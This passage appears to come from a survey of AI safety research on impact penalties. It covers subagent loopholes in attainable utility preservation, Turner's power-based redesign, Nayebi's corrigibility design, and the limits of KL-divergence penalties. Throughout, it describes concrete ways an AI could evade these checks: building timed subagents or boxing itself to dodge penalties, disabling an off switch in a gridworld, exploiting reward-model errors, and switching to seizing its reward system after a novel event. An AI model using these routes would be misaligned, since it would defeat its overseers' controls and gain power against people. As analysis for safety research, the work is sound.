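A natural fix would be to include the subagent's attainable utility in the penalty. The formula would then need a definition of a subagent, and Armstrong doubts anyone can give one. For example, the robot could send a boulder rolling past the red button towards the blue one. Physics fixes the boulder's path, so nobody can say what it would do if it "decided" to go south. A subagent with a fixed program can't turn south either, and it is hard to say why the subagent should count as an agent and the boulder shouldn't.

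According to *Detecting agents and subagents*, somebody could hide an agent in the movements of the solar system or in internet traffic, where it would be hard to find or even define. A superintelligent AI should be easier to notice by its effects, for instance if something suddenly started reorganizing half the sky for space colonization, but that helps only after the subagent has become powerful.

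Another possible fix is to stop comparing what the AI could achieve with what it could have achieved had it done nothing. One commenter thought this comparison created the loophole, but feared that without it the AI would have a reason to stop any person from becoming too good at one of the auxiliary goals. The commenter thought the underlying problem was that the formula does not distinguish a subagent from a human.

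### What a penalty on lost power still prevents

Armstrong then reversed the penalty so that it counts only losses of ability. In this version of the world, the red button is 15 turns from the robot, which gives a value of 0.9^15, or about 0.21. The subagent's parts don't include legs, so the robot has to give up its own.

A robot without legs can't walk to the red button. If the subagent is independent and doesn't go there within 15 turns, the robot's value for R falls from 0.21 to 0, and the robot incurs the full penalty. If the subagent does press the button in that time, there is no penalty until then. But the button gives its reward only once, so afterward nobody can get any more reward for R, and the penalty accumulates every turn.

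The robot can avoid this only by building a subagent that obeys it. The robot never orders the subagent to press the red button, but because it could, its value for R stays up. The subagent can walk past the red button to the blue one, as long as it stays close enough to carry out such an order in time. The penalty therefore still lets the robot use a subagent, but it does keep the robot from becoming weaker, as intended.

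AUP counts both gains and losses, so the subagent must avoid causing either. In Armstrong's example, the red button is 8 turns away and there is only one set of legs. The subagent must stay close enough to reach the button when the robot orders it to, but must take 8 turns to get there. Armstrong compares this to an auxiliary goal that scores how much cash a person is carrying. The person can keep the score low by spending or dropping cash, and keep the ability to raise it by carrying a bank card.

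Armstrong's results for the different combinations are below. The first row covers measures that never refer to a particular agent, which he calls non-indexical.

| Penalty | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| On changes in the world, whoever causes them | subagent defeats it | holds |
| On the AI's losses of ability | subagent defeats it | holds |
| On the AI's gains in ability | subagent defeats it | subagent mostly defeats it |

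With the inaction baseline, the twenty billion questions measure still works when an agent builds a subagent, because it counts a change to Dhaka's air pressure whichever machine caused it. Relative reachability also still works, since it penalizes an agent for losing access to states. AUP mostly fails. Armstrong thought this result was worse for AUP than the table suggests, because AUP is meant to keep an AI from becoming powerful, and a subagent removes that protection. He wrote that, for low impact, it would have been better if the two results had been reversed.

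This makes the choice of baseline awkward, because the inaction baseline, which holds up better against subagents, is also the one that encourages offsetting.

### Lowering the penalty by giving up options

Armstrong's general diagnosis is that AUP measures an AI by the actions it could take in future, so the AI can lower its penalty by restricting those actions, with or without a subagent. In the gridworld, the robot might find a way to stop itself from turning while it walks. It could then go straight down the short corridor past the red button without its ability to press the button ever rising, because it could not turn to press it. The restriction would not affect its plan, since it never meant to turn.

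A subagent is a more flexible way of doing the same thing. In what Armstrong calls the ultimate version, the subagent puts the first robot in a box and promises to obey its orders in certain circumstances that will never arise. The subagent has the same goal as the first robot but far fewer restrictions, because the penalty applies to the robot in the box.

This also explains why Turner's theorem doesn't protect against the strategy. The theorem is about actions that change how well the AI could achieve its goal. Armstrong's robot could have walked down the short corridor from the beginning, and only the penalty deterred it. Building the subagent increases the reward left after the penalty, but it need not improve the robot's ability to reach the blue button.

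### From one red button to many goals

The gridworld has one auxiliary goal, whereas a real AI would face many, and its subagent would have to keep all of them balanced at once. The robot in the gridworld also knows exactly how its world works. Turner pointed out that Armstrong had also implicitly expanded what the robot can do, by letting it make requests of the subagent and load it with programs that depend on everything that has happened so far.

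Some additional goals are easy to balance. If there were a green button to the west as well as the red one, the same two-turn pause would let the robot reach either of them first. It is harder to balance a goal that the robot would achieve by standing still, such as keeping the room as it is. The subagent is programmed to take idleness as a sign that the robot is not pursuing an auxiliary goal, so it would start moving things about, and the robot would be less able to keep the room undisturbed. Armstrong suggested that the robot could arrange a clear signal to show whether it was pursuing an auxiliary goal, or even let the subagent read its mind. A robot that wanted the room undisturbed would give the signal and the subagent would stop, but the real robot never gives it.

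Inaction rollouts make this harder. In the simulated futures, the robot idles for a while before it pursues anything, and by then the subagent has been at work. If the subagent has broken a vase, no signal can restore the robot's chance of having an intact one. The subagent can therefore gain a great deal of power, but it can't destroy anything that an auxiliary goal depends on unless it can restore it. How much this protects people depends on which goals are on the list. A goal of having an intact vase protects the vase, but goals about the positions of boxes would not.

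Building the subagent may also use up materials needed for the auxiliary goals. Armstrong notes that the subagent would have to make up for this, but he gives three reasons to expect that a capable AI would manage. It would have many more possible actions than a robot in a grid. The subagent would be intelligent, so it could satisfy several conditions at once. And the AI doesn't need a penalty of zero, only a smaller one than it would otherwise get. For example, if the AI would change 100 attainable utilities by 0.01 each by doing the job itself, its penalty would be 1. A subagent that kept 80 of them unchanged and let the other 20 change by 0.01 each would reduce the penalty to 0.2.

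A reviewer for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research in the field, thought the penalty might still rule out a powerful subagent. An AI that can build subagents could achieve an auxiliary goal by building one specialized for it. If specialized subagents are easier to make than general ones, spending the materials on a general one would reduce the AI's prospects for all the auxiliary goals at once, and the penalty would be high. Armstrong replied that the subagent would have the same objective as the first AI, including a penalty that refers only to the first AI, so it could keep that penalty low by strengthening or weakening the first AI as needed. His reply applies once the subagent is running and doesn't address the penalty for building it, so the question remains open.

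Adding more goals makes balancing harder but may also make the AI useless. Armstrong thought that a rich enough set would resemble the twenty billion questions measure and probably make the AI do nothing. Turner disagreed, giving the example of every goal that can be calculated as a weighted sum of the pixels in the AI's camera image. This set is very large but doesn't amount to a list of facts about the world. But a subagent working out of the camera's view would not affect these goals unless it changed what the AI could later do or see.

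Armstrong worked out these programs by hand. They show that a low AUP penalty doesn't prove an agent has little power, though they don't show that a trained agent would discover them. Turner agreed that an agent can make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its actual power, and he called this the main open problem in impact measurement. His partial answer was to change which abilities the penalty measures, starting with the AI's ability to achieve its own goal.

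## Penalizing the AI's own gain in power: the main reply

Armstrong's robot escaped most of the AUP penalty because the penalty covered its ability to pursue a goal it didn't have. The robot could keep that ability low without hindering its own goal. In 2020 Turner therefore proposed penalizing the AI's ability to achieve the goal it does have. His argument starts from a conjecture about why an AI with the wrong goal would cause a catastrophe.

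### The conjecture about power

Suppose a farmer builds a settlement, and a rival takes it over, fortifies it and hires guards to keep the farmer out. The rival can now do almost anything with the land, including give it back, while the farmer has lost nearly all use of it. Turner uses a story like this to show that one agent often gains power by taking it from another. He calls an event an objective catastrophe if it destroys the ability of many different agents to get what they want, as an asteroid strike would.

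Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture is that when an AI's goals differ from ours, the best plans for achieving them tend to be catastrophic because those plans gain power. For example, an AI that wants paperclips has nothing against people, but it can make more paperclips if it controls the factories, the electricity and its own off switch. Turner derives the conjecture from two claims. The first is that people can still achieve much of what they value, even after serious setbacks, as long as they keep control of the future. The second is that an AI's only realistic reason to take that control away is to get more of what it wants.

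He allows for exceptions. An AI that aimed to hurt people would cause a catastrophe whether or not it wanted power, and an AI that managed a power grid badly might set off a nuclear war. He also leaves out the combined effects of many organizations running such systems at once.

If the conjecture is true, the penalty doesn't need a list of harms. An AI told to make paperclips without gaining power could not build dozens of factories or copy itself, but it could make its one machine slightly more efficient.

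Krakovna doubts the conjecture. Pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could be catastrophic without anybody taking over the world. She imagines an AI that designs new viruses and accidentally lets one escape. The pandemic doesn't help the AI design more viruses, so a penalty on its power wouldn't apply to the pandemic, although it would apply to reading biology textbooks. Turner thought that power-seeking might still be the main way a very intelligent system causes great harm, because such a system would realize that breaking things gets it into trouble and would avoid doing so while people could still switch it off. This reply works for harm that people notice in time to respond, which may not include an escaped virus.

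Turner and his co-authors also proved theorems about when the best plan for a goal involves gaining power. The theorems apply only to perfect planners that can observe their whole environment, which Turner accepts is unrealistic. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad questions how much such theorems tell us about the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence.

When Turner finished his series of posts on the subject, he gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true. If it is true, he thought there was an 85% chance that a penalty really capturing the idea of power would prevent catastrophe. The chance of both is about 60%, but he gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists. He later warned that the posts treat reward as specifying an AI's goal, which he had come to see as a misconception because reward shapes a trained system without necessarily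 becoming its goal. His redesign is therefore for an AI that does maximize its score.

### Replacing the auxiliary goal with the AI's own

Turner started from a version of AUP with one auxiliary goal, survival, which gives 1 when the AI is running and 0 when it is not. This is a good stand-in for power, since almost anything that makes an AI more powerful also helps it stay switched on. But a device that detects which goal the AI is pursuing could keep the AI's measured ability to survive at the old level, however much power the AI gained for its real goal.

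He therefore replaced survival with the AI's own task. Let the AI's *prospects* be the task reward it could still earn if it pursued the task as well as possible from then on, ignoring the penalty. The value of an action is the reward it earns now plus the AI's prospects afterwards. The penalty becomes:

penalty = λ × |value of the action − value of idling| ÷ value of idling

One might object that this AI maximizes its reward after the penalty, so it could try to keep its measured prospects low while its real ones soared. Turner answers with an inequality that holds in every situation:

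most task reward the AI could earn ≥ most reward it could earn after the penalty

The inequality holds because a penalty can only subtract from a plan's task reward, which is at most the best task reward available. If a machine held the AI's prospects for its task down to 0.5, the AI could earn at most 0.5 after the penalty, so it would have no reason to build the machine. For Armstrong's robot, the penalty would now measure the robot's prospects of getting the blue button pressed.

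### Three corrections to the new penalty

The new formula also had faults, which Turner corrected one at a time. The table shows the penalty for a paperclip-making AI after each change. For simplicity, later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

| Action | Reward now | Prospects afterwards | Own goal | Immediate reward ignored | Rescaled | Only increases count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
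| Run the machine | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.04λ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use up the spare wire | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10λ | 0.20λ | 0.25λ | 0 |
| Repair a second machine | 0 | 0.52 | 0.04λ | 0.04λ | 0.05λ | 0.05λ |
| Seize other factories | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80λ | 0.80λ | λ | λ |

If only the goal is replaced, the AI is penalized for running its machine, because the paperclips it makes count as a change in value. Turner corrected this by comparing only the prospects that follow each action. The AI can then earn as much reward as it likes in the current step, provided its future abilities stay the same. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for the AI to grab whatever reward it can get in a single step.

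The next fault was dividing the penalty by the value of idling. That value grows as the AI becomes more powerful, so the penalty shrinks. Turner thought it should grow instead. An AI might raise its prospects from 0.5 to 0.9 by being useful and taking basic security precautions, but going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power from people. He divided instead by what the AI loses by idling, which is the value of the best available action minus the value of idling. If an AI can raise its prospects from 0.95 to 0.99, the old penalty for doing so is about 0.04λ and the new one is λ.

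The rescaling also matters for shutdown. If designers plan to switch the AI off in five minutes, it can idle for one step and still stop them afterwards. Acting at once therefore improves its prospects very little, and the old penalty for preventing the shutdown would be close to zero. The rescaled penalty stays large because it divides that tiny improvement by the tiny loss from idling. If idling loses nothing, the division is impossible, and Turner's rule is that the AI does nothing.

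The last change was to stop penalizing losses. Cautious plans often reduce the AI's prospects, as using up the wire does, and Turner didn't want to discourage them. The final formula is:

penalty = λ × (prospects after the action − prospects after idling) ÷ cost of idling, or 0 if the action doesn't improve the AI's prospects

Turner thought the definition of idling was the only arbitrary choice left. He believed even a randomly chosen action would work, unless it systematically helped the AI gain power.

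### The off-switch test

Turner checked the result on the off-switch gridworld. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square, but it shuts down after two turns unless it disables the switch. The version of AUP with auxiliary goals, which learned by trial and error, disabled the switch and reached the goal whenever λ was 1 or less. The redesigned version did so only when λ was 0.125 or less.

The old agent's only substantial penalty came from reaching the goal and had little to do with the switch. Reaching the goal ended the level, so the agent lost all its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals and received a penalty of about λ. Its score was roughly 1 − λ, which made the trip worthwhile until λ passed 1. The redesigned agent has no penalty for finishing the level, because losses no longer count, but it is penalized for following the best route to the goal. After rescaling, each step of that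 route has a penalty of about λ, so a route with *n* such steps scores about 1 − *n*λ. This gives a threshold of 0.125 for a route of about eight steps.

In this test, the redesign is therefore safe over a much wider range of penalty weights. But the right behaviour in this gridworld is to let the shutdown happen, so an agent penalized too heavily to do anything would also pass. Krakovna asked for a test in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. A good penalty should produce the first outcome, but she suspected that this one would produce only the other two, depending on λ. Turner had left open whether the formula leads to mild plans in richer environments.

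### A subagent that loses nothing by a pause

Armstrong replied with an example of a subagent that also escapes the redesigned penalty, based on a problem a commenter had spotted earlier. Suppose the AI needs ten turns to build a subagent that will pursue the AI's task without restraint. The AI programs the subagent so that if it is finished on turn 10, it holds the AI back for one turn and then starts work, but if it is finished on turn 11, it starts work immediately.

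| Turn | If the AI keeps building | If the AI pauses once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | it finishes the subagent | it has one turn of building left |
| 11 | the subagent holds the AI back | it finishes the subagent |
| 12 | the subagent starts work | the subagent starts work |

The subagent starts on turn 12 whether the AI builds or idles, so building never gives the AI better prospects than idling does, and the penalty for building is zero. Once the subagent is running, the AI idles forever without a penalty, like Armstrong's first robot.

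The inequality still holds, but it doesn't help. It limits what the AI can earn to the level of its prospects, while the penalty measures only the difference between its prospects after acting and after idling. The AI's prospects can therefore be as high as it likes without penalty, as long as idling would leave them equally high. The timed program also makes idling an action that helps the AI gain power, which is the one kind of comparison action Turner had warned about.

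Turner's rule that the AI does nothing when it loses nothing by idling would block this plan if the subagent were the best plan available, but Armstrong assumed only that it was close to the best. Suppose that seizing resources directly would be slightly better. Idling delays the direct seizure, so the AI loses a little by idling and the rule doesn't apply. Each step of the direct seizure has a penalty of about λ, while each step of building the subagent still has none.

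Turner's longer comparison, in which the AI idles for some time in both cases, would make this harder. If the comparison covers a week and the AI switches the subagent on before waiting, the subagent works for that week, whereas it wouldn't exist if the AI had skipped that last step. The measure would probably detect this difference, unless the subagent did nothing until the week was over.

Turner basically agreed with Armstrong's general diagnosis about AIs that restrict their own future actions, and wondered whether some design could remove the incentive to do so. He also thought that the AI had a reason to commit itself to permanent idleness as early as possible, and listed this among the main remaining problems. Critics had often said that some problem doomed AUP, and each time he had found that a different design choice solved it, so he expected the same here. But he admitted that none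 of the other improvements had solved this problem, which was some evidence that it was harder.

That history also fits Yudkowsky's argument about the nearest unblocked strategy. Turner's change of goal removed the loopholes that depended on an auxiliary goal, and the next loophole appeared in the definition of idling, which he had not changed. Krakovna noted that the formula already contained several fixes for particular faults, and suspected there were more faults to find.

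### Intent verification

Intent verification, Turner's rule from 2018, might also stop the timed subagent. In its exact form, the rule gives the AI a penalty of 1.01 for any step that doesn't leave it better placed to achieve its own goal than idling would. Rewards in that version could not exceed 1, so the AI would never take a step that failed the test.

The rule needs actions to be divided finely, because an action as broad as "go to the shop and buy food" could include a detour. For such cases, Turner suggested restricting the AI to steps it would take without the penalty. The AI would follow the plan it prefers and stop when the plan's impact became too great.

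The rule would catch the timed subagent as Armstrong described it, since each step of building it leaves the AI no better off than idling. But the AI could pass the test with a small penalty by making the subagent's delay slightly unreliable, like the device that works only 99% of the time. The rescaling might magnify that penalty, because it divides by the cost of idling, so the outcome would depend on what other plans the AI had.

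Intent verification and the redesigned penalty also conflict somewhat. A step has to improve the AI's position to pass the test, but any improvement in its later prospects incurs the penalty. Only steps that earn their reward immediately fully satisfy both. In the paperclip example, running the machine incurs no penalty. Using up the spare wire fails the test, because its total value is 0.45 and idling is worth 0.50. Repairing the second machine passes but incurs a penalty of 0.05λ. An AI with both rules would be penalized for almost any investment, including harmless ones.

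### Starting tight and relaxing slowly

The other safeguard is the usual one of starting with a high λ and lowering it. An AI with a loose penalty might pretend to be harmless, but Turner expected one with a tight penalty to do the best it could within its limits. He proved a condition under which a useful plan becomes the AI's best option before any catastrophic plan does.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the designers are satisfied with any safe plan that earns at least 0.6. One safe plan available to the AI earns 0.9 and has an impact of at most 1. Every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least 10.

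- At λ = 0.3, the useful plan scores at least 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. An unsatisfactory plan earns less than 0.6 before any penalty, and a catastrophe scores at most 1 − 3 = −2. The AI therefore picks a plan that satisfies the designers.
- A catastrophe scores no better than doing nothing until λ falls below 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1.

Designers who lower λ gradually will find a satisfactory plan by the time it reaches 0.3, and they would have to lower it to less than a third of that value before a catastrophe could be the best plan. Turner's general result requires only that catastrophes have at least ten times the impact of useful plans and that the useful plans differ in reward by at least 0.3. He thought the resulting margin was probably more than necessary. The designers don't have to list the catastrophic plans or know how much reward they earn.

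But the margin is only relative, so the designers also need a safe starting point and a small enough step. Turner proposed using his paperclip unit to set both.

This makes λ easier to choose, but only if the impact measure already assigns catastrophes ten times the impact of useful work. The timed subagent violates that condition, because its measured impact is close to zero. The rescaled penalty is also about λ for the best available action, whether that action gains the AI a little power or a lot. Fetching coffee in ten steps, when that is the best thing the AI can do, has a total penalty of about 10λ, while seizing a country's factories in a single step would have a penalty of about λ. A real seizure would take many steps, but its total penalty would then depend on how the designer divides time into steps as well as on how much power the AI gains.

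Relaxing the penalty slowly also takes patience. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, warned that people would be tempted to get greedy and keep loosening it. In a discussion of the *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Turner listed pressure from competitors as one of his reasons, since people cut corners on safety measures that add overhead. He counted as overhead the computation, the implementation and the extra training time needed if designers start with a cautious AI and raise its limits slowly.

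### Safe, useful and independent of values

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that any impact measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan, and still leave the AI able to do useful things. He thought that designers of impact measures concentrated on the first two goals and said little about the third. For example, a constant penalty of 1.01 on every action meets nearly all of Turner's requirements for a good measure, but it makes the AI do nothing.

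Shah argued that under the original AUP, small side effects on people's behaviour might be enough to stop the AI from working. Suppose people fully accept the reference action, making one paperclip, but anything else the AI does makes them slightly more likely to switch it off. Every other action then changes all of the AI's prospects, so the penalty may rule out everything but making the paperclip.

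He thought the redesign made this worse, because he couldn't see how an AI could pursue a goal without becoming more able to achieve it. Any plan that takes several steps works by putting the AI in a better position to earn reward later. If the formula penalizes this, the AI can only take whatever reward is available immediately, which would make it nearly useless. Krakovna likewise expected the AI to either do nothing or maximize its task reward, depending on λ.

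Turner answered with the example of a factory owner who tells a manager to make as many paperclips as possible this month, without upgrading the machines or increasing the factory's capacity. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah replied that this instruction makes sense only because it forbids two specific things that people already understand. He wasn't sure whether the manager was allowed to repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours or switch to steel that produced fewer defects. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions but said he still felt there was a real distinction to capture.

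Shah's worry about safety is separate. People care about their own ability to get what they want, but the formula limits the AI's ability to get something else. Limiting the AI's ability protects people's only if both depend on how much power the AI has. Shah accepted that keeping the AI's power low would probably work, but he didn't believe the formula would do that unless λ was so high that the AI did nothing.

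Another commenter found a gap in Turner's informal idea of power as a change in what an agent expects to achieve. A perfect planner in a predictable world already expects every advantage it will later gain, so its expectations never change while it follows its plan. Its expectations for auxiliary goals do change, because its plan isn't the best one for those goals. The older version of AUP is therefore a better indicator of power, but it is also the version that Armstrong's first subagents could get around.

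Turner later conceded that Shah and others had given good arguments against his equations, though he remained slightly more optimistic than they were about using the AI's own reward for very capable systems. He called that approach wildly inappropriate for ordinary side effects. He also accepted that even a perfect version would be of limited use, because preventing other people's dangerous AIs from doing harm probably takes power, and designers couldn't give that job to an AI that isn't allowed to gain any.

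### A later version that ranks impact above reward

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses AUP as one part of a larger design. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it and switch it off. The agent in this design maximizes a weighted sum of five terms, in this order of priority:

1. waiting for a person's approval before acting
2. keeping the off switch working
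3. telling the truth
4. having a low impact, according to a form of AUP
5. doing its task

The impact term goes back to auxiliary goals instead of using the agent's own. Since the agent may not know the true state of the world, the formula uses its beliefs:

impact = the average, over all auxiliary goals, of |expected score before the action − expected score after it|

In the simplest setting, a one-round game, each auxiliary goal just scores a state of the world. For example, a goal might give 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't. This makes the measure closer to Armstrong and Levinstein's twenty billion questions than to Turner's estimates of how well an AI could pursue a goal.

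The weights are far enough apart that the agent never gains by sacrificing a higher-weighted term for a lower-weighted one. If the task reward lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest nonzero impact penalty is 0.01, the weight on impact must be more than 200 times the weight on the task, so that no task reward is worth even the smallest measured impact. Nayebi proves that the best policy in the one-round game is always to wait for approval, send only truthful messages and keep the impact term at zero. The proof assumes that the agent can always choose a truthful message with zero impact.

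This solves the problem of setting λ, but Shah's trade-off remains and now depends on the choice of auxiliary goals. If the goals cover only the off switch and the power supply, the agent can do a great deal, and the impact term doesn't penalize harm to anything else. If they cover most of what people care about, the agent can change very little. The proofs don't require any particular choice of goals.

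For agents that act over many rounds, Nayebi includes an explicit action for creating a subagent and requires every subagent to inherit all five terms. This deals with Armstrong's problem by stipulation. The requirement may be realistic for software that can start new programs only through a channel its designers control. But it wouldn't cover a subagent built from spare parts, like the one in Armstrong's gridworld, or a program that the agent writes and a person later runs.

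The guarantee for many rounds holds only under demanding conditions. The safety terms must outweigh anything the agent could gain in later rounds by breaking a rule now. According to the paper, raising the weights can achieve this only if γ, the factor by which the agent discounts each later round, is below a limit of at most a third. At a third, a reward five rounds away counts for less than half a percent of an immediate one. For higher γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. Clipping the task reward alone wouldn't be enough once γ reaches a half, because the weights on the safety terms in later rounds would by themselves exceed the margin in the present one.

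The bound on the chance of a violation is also proportional to the errors in the agent's planning and in its learned estimates of the five terms, and it grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ at a third and ten rounds, the bound multiplies these errors by about 29,500, so they would have to be tiny for it to be useful.

Even this guarantee no longer applies if an attacker can modify the agent. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules, though the check becomes feasible over a fixed number of steps. The paper suggests measuring impact as a distance between a language model's internal states. This works for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, and the paper leaves longer tasks and robots to future work.

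Nayebi concludes that the remaining task, estimating the five terms accurately, is an ordinary machine-learning problem. But the theorem requires those estimates to be nearly right for every possible history, including the unusual ones that a strong optimizer would look for. A designer who could meet that requirement for the impact term would already have an impact measure with few gaps for the AI to find.

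## Staying close to a trusted policy: penalties on unusual behaviour

The penalties described so far measure change, either in the world or in what the AI can do, and a strong optimizer searches for changes that the formula misses. Other penalties measure how far the AI's behaviour departs from a trusted policy, such as the way careful people do the same job. If those people would almost never build a second robot or steer a hurricane towards a city, an AI that did either would incur a large penalty, without anyone having to work out the effects on the world.

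### KL divergence

The usual measure of this departure is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL divergence = the sum, over all actions, of P(action) × ln(P(action) ÷ T(action))

P is the probability that the AI takes the action, and T is the probability that the trusted policy takes it. The divergence is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. It is 0 if the two policies are the same, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart by their actions.

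Suppose an AI processes invoices, and when one looks odd it can either ask a manager or pay it. The table gives the divergence for one such decision.

| | Trusted policy pays 1% of the time | Trusted policy pays one time in a million | Trusted policy never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pays 1% of the time | 0 | 0.08 | infinite |
| AI pays half the time | 1.6 | 6.2 | infinite |
| AI always pays | 4.6 | 13.8 | infinite |

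If the AI always pays, the divergence is ln(1 ÷ T), where T is the probability that the trusted policy pays. A limit of 10 nats lets an AI always do something that the trusted policy does one time in 22,000, and a limit of 20 nats lets it always do something that the trusted policy does one time in 485 million. But no finite limit lets it do something that the trusted policy never does, which is the main attraction of KL divergence as a safety measure.

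Developers use this penalty when they train language models with human feedback. They start with a base model that predicts text, collect people's judgements of its replies, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximize:

score = reward model's score − λ × KL divergence from the base model

The reward model always has some errors, so the penalty is supposed to keep the language model's output close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately.

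### Very high reward at a tiny divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when the penalty can do this. They treat the reward as the sum of a reply's true value and an error, and find that the answer depends on how often the base model produces replies with very large errors.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Kwa and colleagues proved that if a quantity is heavy-tailed under the base policy, other policies can raise its average as high as we like while keeping the KL divergence as close to zero as we like. These policies behave like the base policy nearly all the time and very occasionally produce an enormous value.

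Suppose the probability that a reply from the base model has an error above *x* is 1 ÷ *x*³ (a heavy tail) or, for comparison, e⁻ˣ (a light tail). Each policy below raises the average error by about 10 or more.

| Error the new policy aims for | How often it succeeds | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 100 | 10% of replies | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| above 1,000 | 1% of replies | 0.15 | 9.9 |
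| above 1,000,000 | 0.001% of replies | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make the penalty negligible by aiming for rarer and larger errors. This doesn't work with the light tail, where any policy that raises the average by 10 has a divergence of at least about 7.6. In the bottom row, 99.999% of the replies are as good as they were before training, so the true value hasn't risen even though the reward has.

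If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with a divergence near zero, yet their true value ends up no higher than the base model's. If both are light-tailed and independent of each other, the penalty works, and relaxing it raises the true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper limit.

"Catastrophic" here means only that the optimization achieved nothing, but the theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including harm. If harm is heavy-tailed because the base policy has a tiny chance of causing an enormous disaster, some policies with very little divergence from the base policy have a very large expected harm.

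The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues thought that with a fixed penalty weight, the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together, perhaps with real gains. They were more worried about developers who cap the divergence or keep adjusting the weight λ to hold it at a target. The true value is then capped too, and once the reward is large, making the errors more extreme raises it more than improving the replies does. Limiting the reward prevents this but can cause other problems. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid losses beyond the limit.

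### What two reward models showed

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. They gave the models 30,000 strings of random tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave Starling another 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, except that Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

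They also searched directly for text that Starling would overrate. The best text they found was very unlikely under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, and they could not search them all, so a stronger search might still find a heavy tail.

Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on the true value, which Kwa and colleagues think they do in practice. Suppose a reward model judges very good and very bad replies perfectly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors average zero, yet the replies with the highest rewards are mediocre ones that it happened to overrate. Earlier experiments by Leo Gao and co-authors found that training too hard against a reward model makes replies worse, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this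 kind of dependence is the cause. They concluded that the KL penalty cannot fully explain why training with human feedback has worked.

### When the trusted policy is only a prediction

Kwa and colleagues' theorem concerns errors in the reward. The trusted policy can also cause problems, because a base model only predicts what people would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI can stay close to this prediction and still behave in ways that people wouldn't.

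Suppose the people in the invoice example never pay an odd invoice, but a model trained to imitate them pays 1% of the time because its training data has too few cases to rule out paying. The model is a good imitation, since the people's divergence from it is only 0.01. An AI that also pays 1% of the time has a divergence of 0 from the model but an infinite divergence from the people.

Their main theorem implies that the problem is worse with a strong optimizer. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might describe human behaviour and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

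1. Take any program that predicts people well. Another program behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward.
2. The two programs have made the same predictions so far, so no amount of past data favours either of them.
3. The program that switches is longer only by the code that recognizes the event and searches for reward. If this takes 20 extra bits, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the other program's weight.
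4. The AI waits for the event and then acts like the program that switches. Its total divergence is at most about 14 nats (20 × ln 2), however long it continues.

Real code for the search would probably take more than 20 bits, but the number of bits doesn't depend on how much the AI gains or how harmful its plan is. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with settings where the only way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever is something like taking control of the system that gives the reward. The penalty would allow this even if the people the model imitates would never do it.

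More training data helps very little. With more data, more kinds of events have already happened, so the simplest event that hasn't happened takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues proved that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

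They don't blame KL divergence for this. Total variation distance, which adds up the differences between the probabilities two policies give each action, would be worse. If that distance is limited instead, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the trusted policy is perfect and never takes them.

### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues then tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The AI played a teacher and Mixtral played the student. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher earned that score. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the base model for the penalty.

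They first tried the usual fixed penalty weight, but once the teacher found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter. When they raised the weight enough to prevent this, the teacher never learned anything. They therefore gave each teacher a fixed limit of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode.

With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student answered with silence, which the scoring model rated as neutral, so each exchange earned 0.5. The teacher used much of its limit in the first few exchanges. After that, silence was the obvious continuation of the transcript, so it added almost nothing to the divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more exchanges into the episode. With a limit of 10 nats, it fell silent less reliably.

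| Comparison | Judged better |
|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat teacher | base model, 85% of the time |
| Base model and 20-nat teacher | base model, 89% of the time |
| 10-nat and 20-nat teachers | 10-nat teacher, 82% of the time |

Another language model, GPT-3.5, made these judgements. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 teaching conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is talking. If they are right, the 10-nat teacher diverged by more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the data, and stayed within its limit only because the base model gave too high a probability to continuing a simple pattern.

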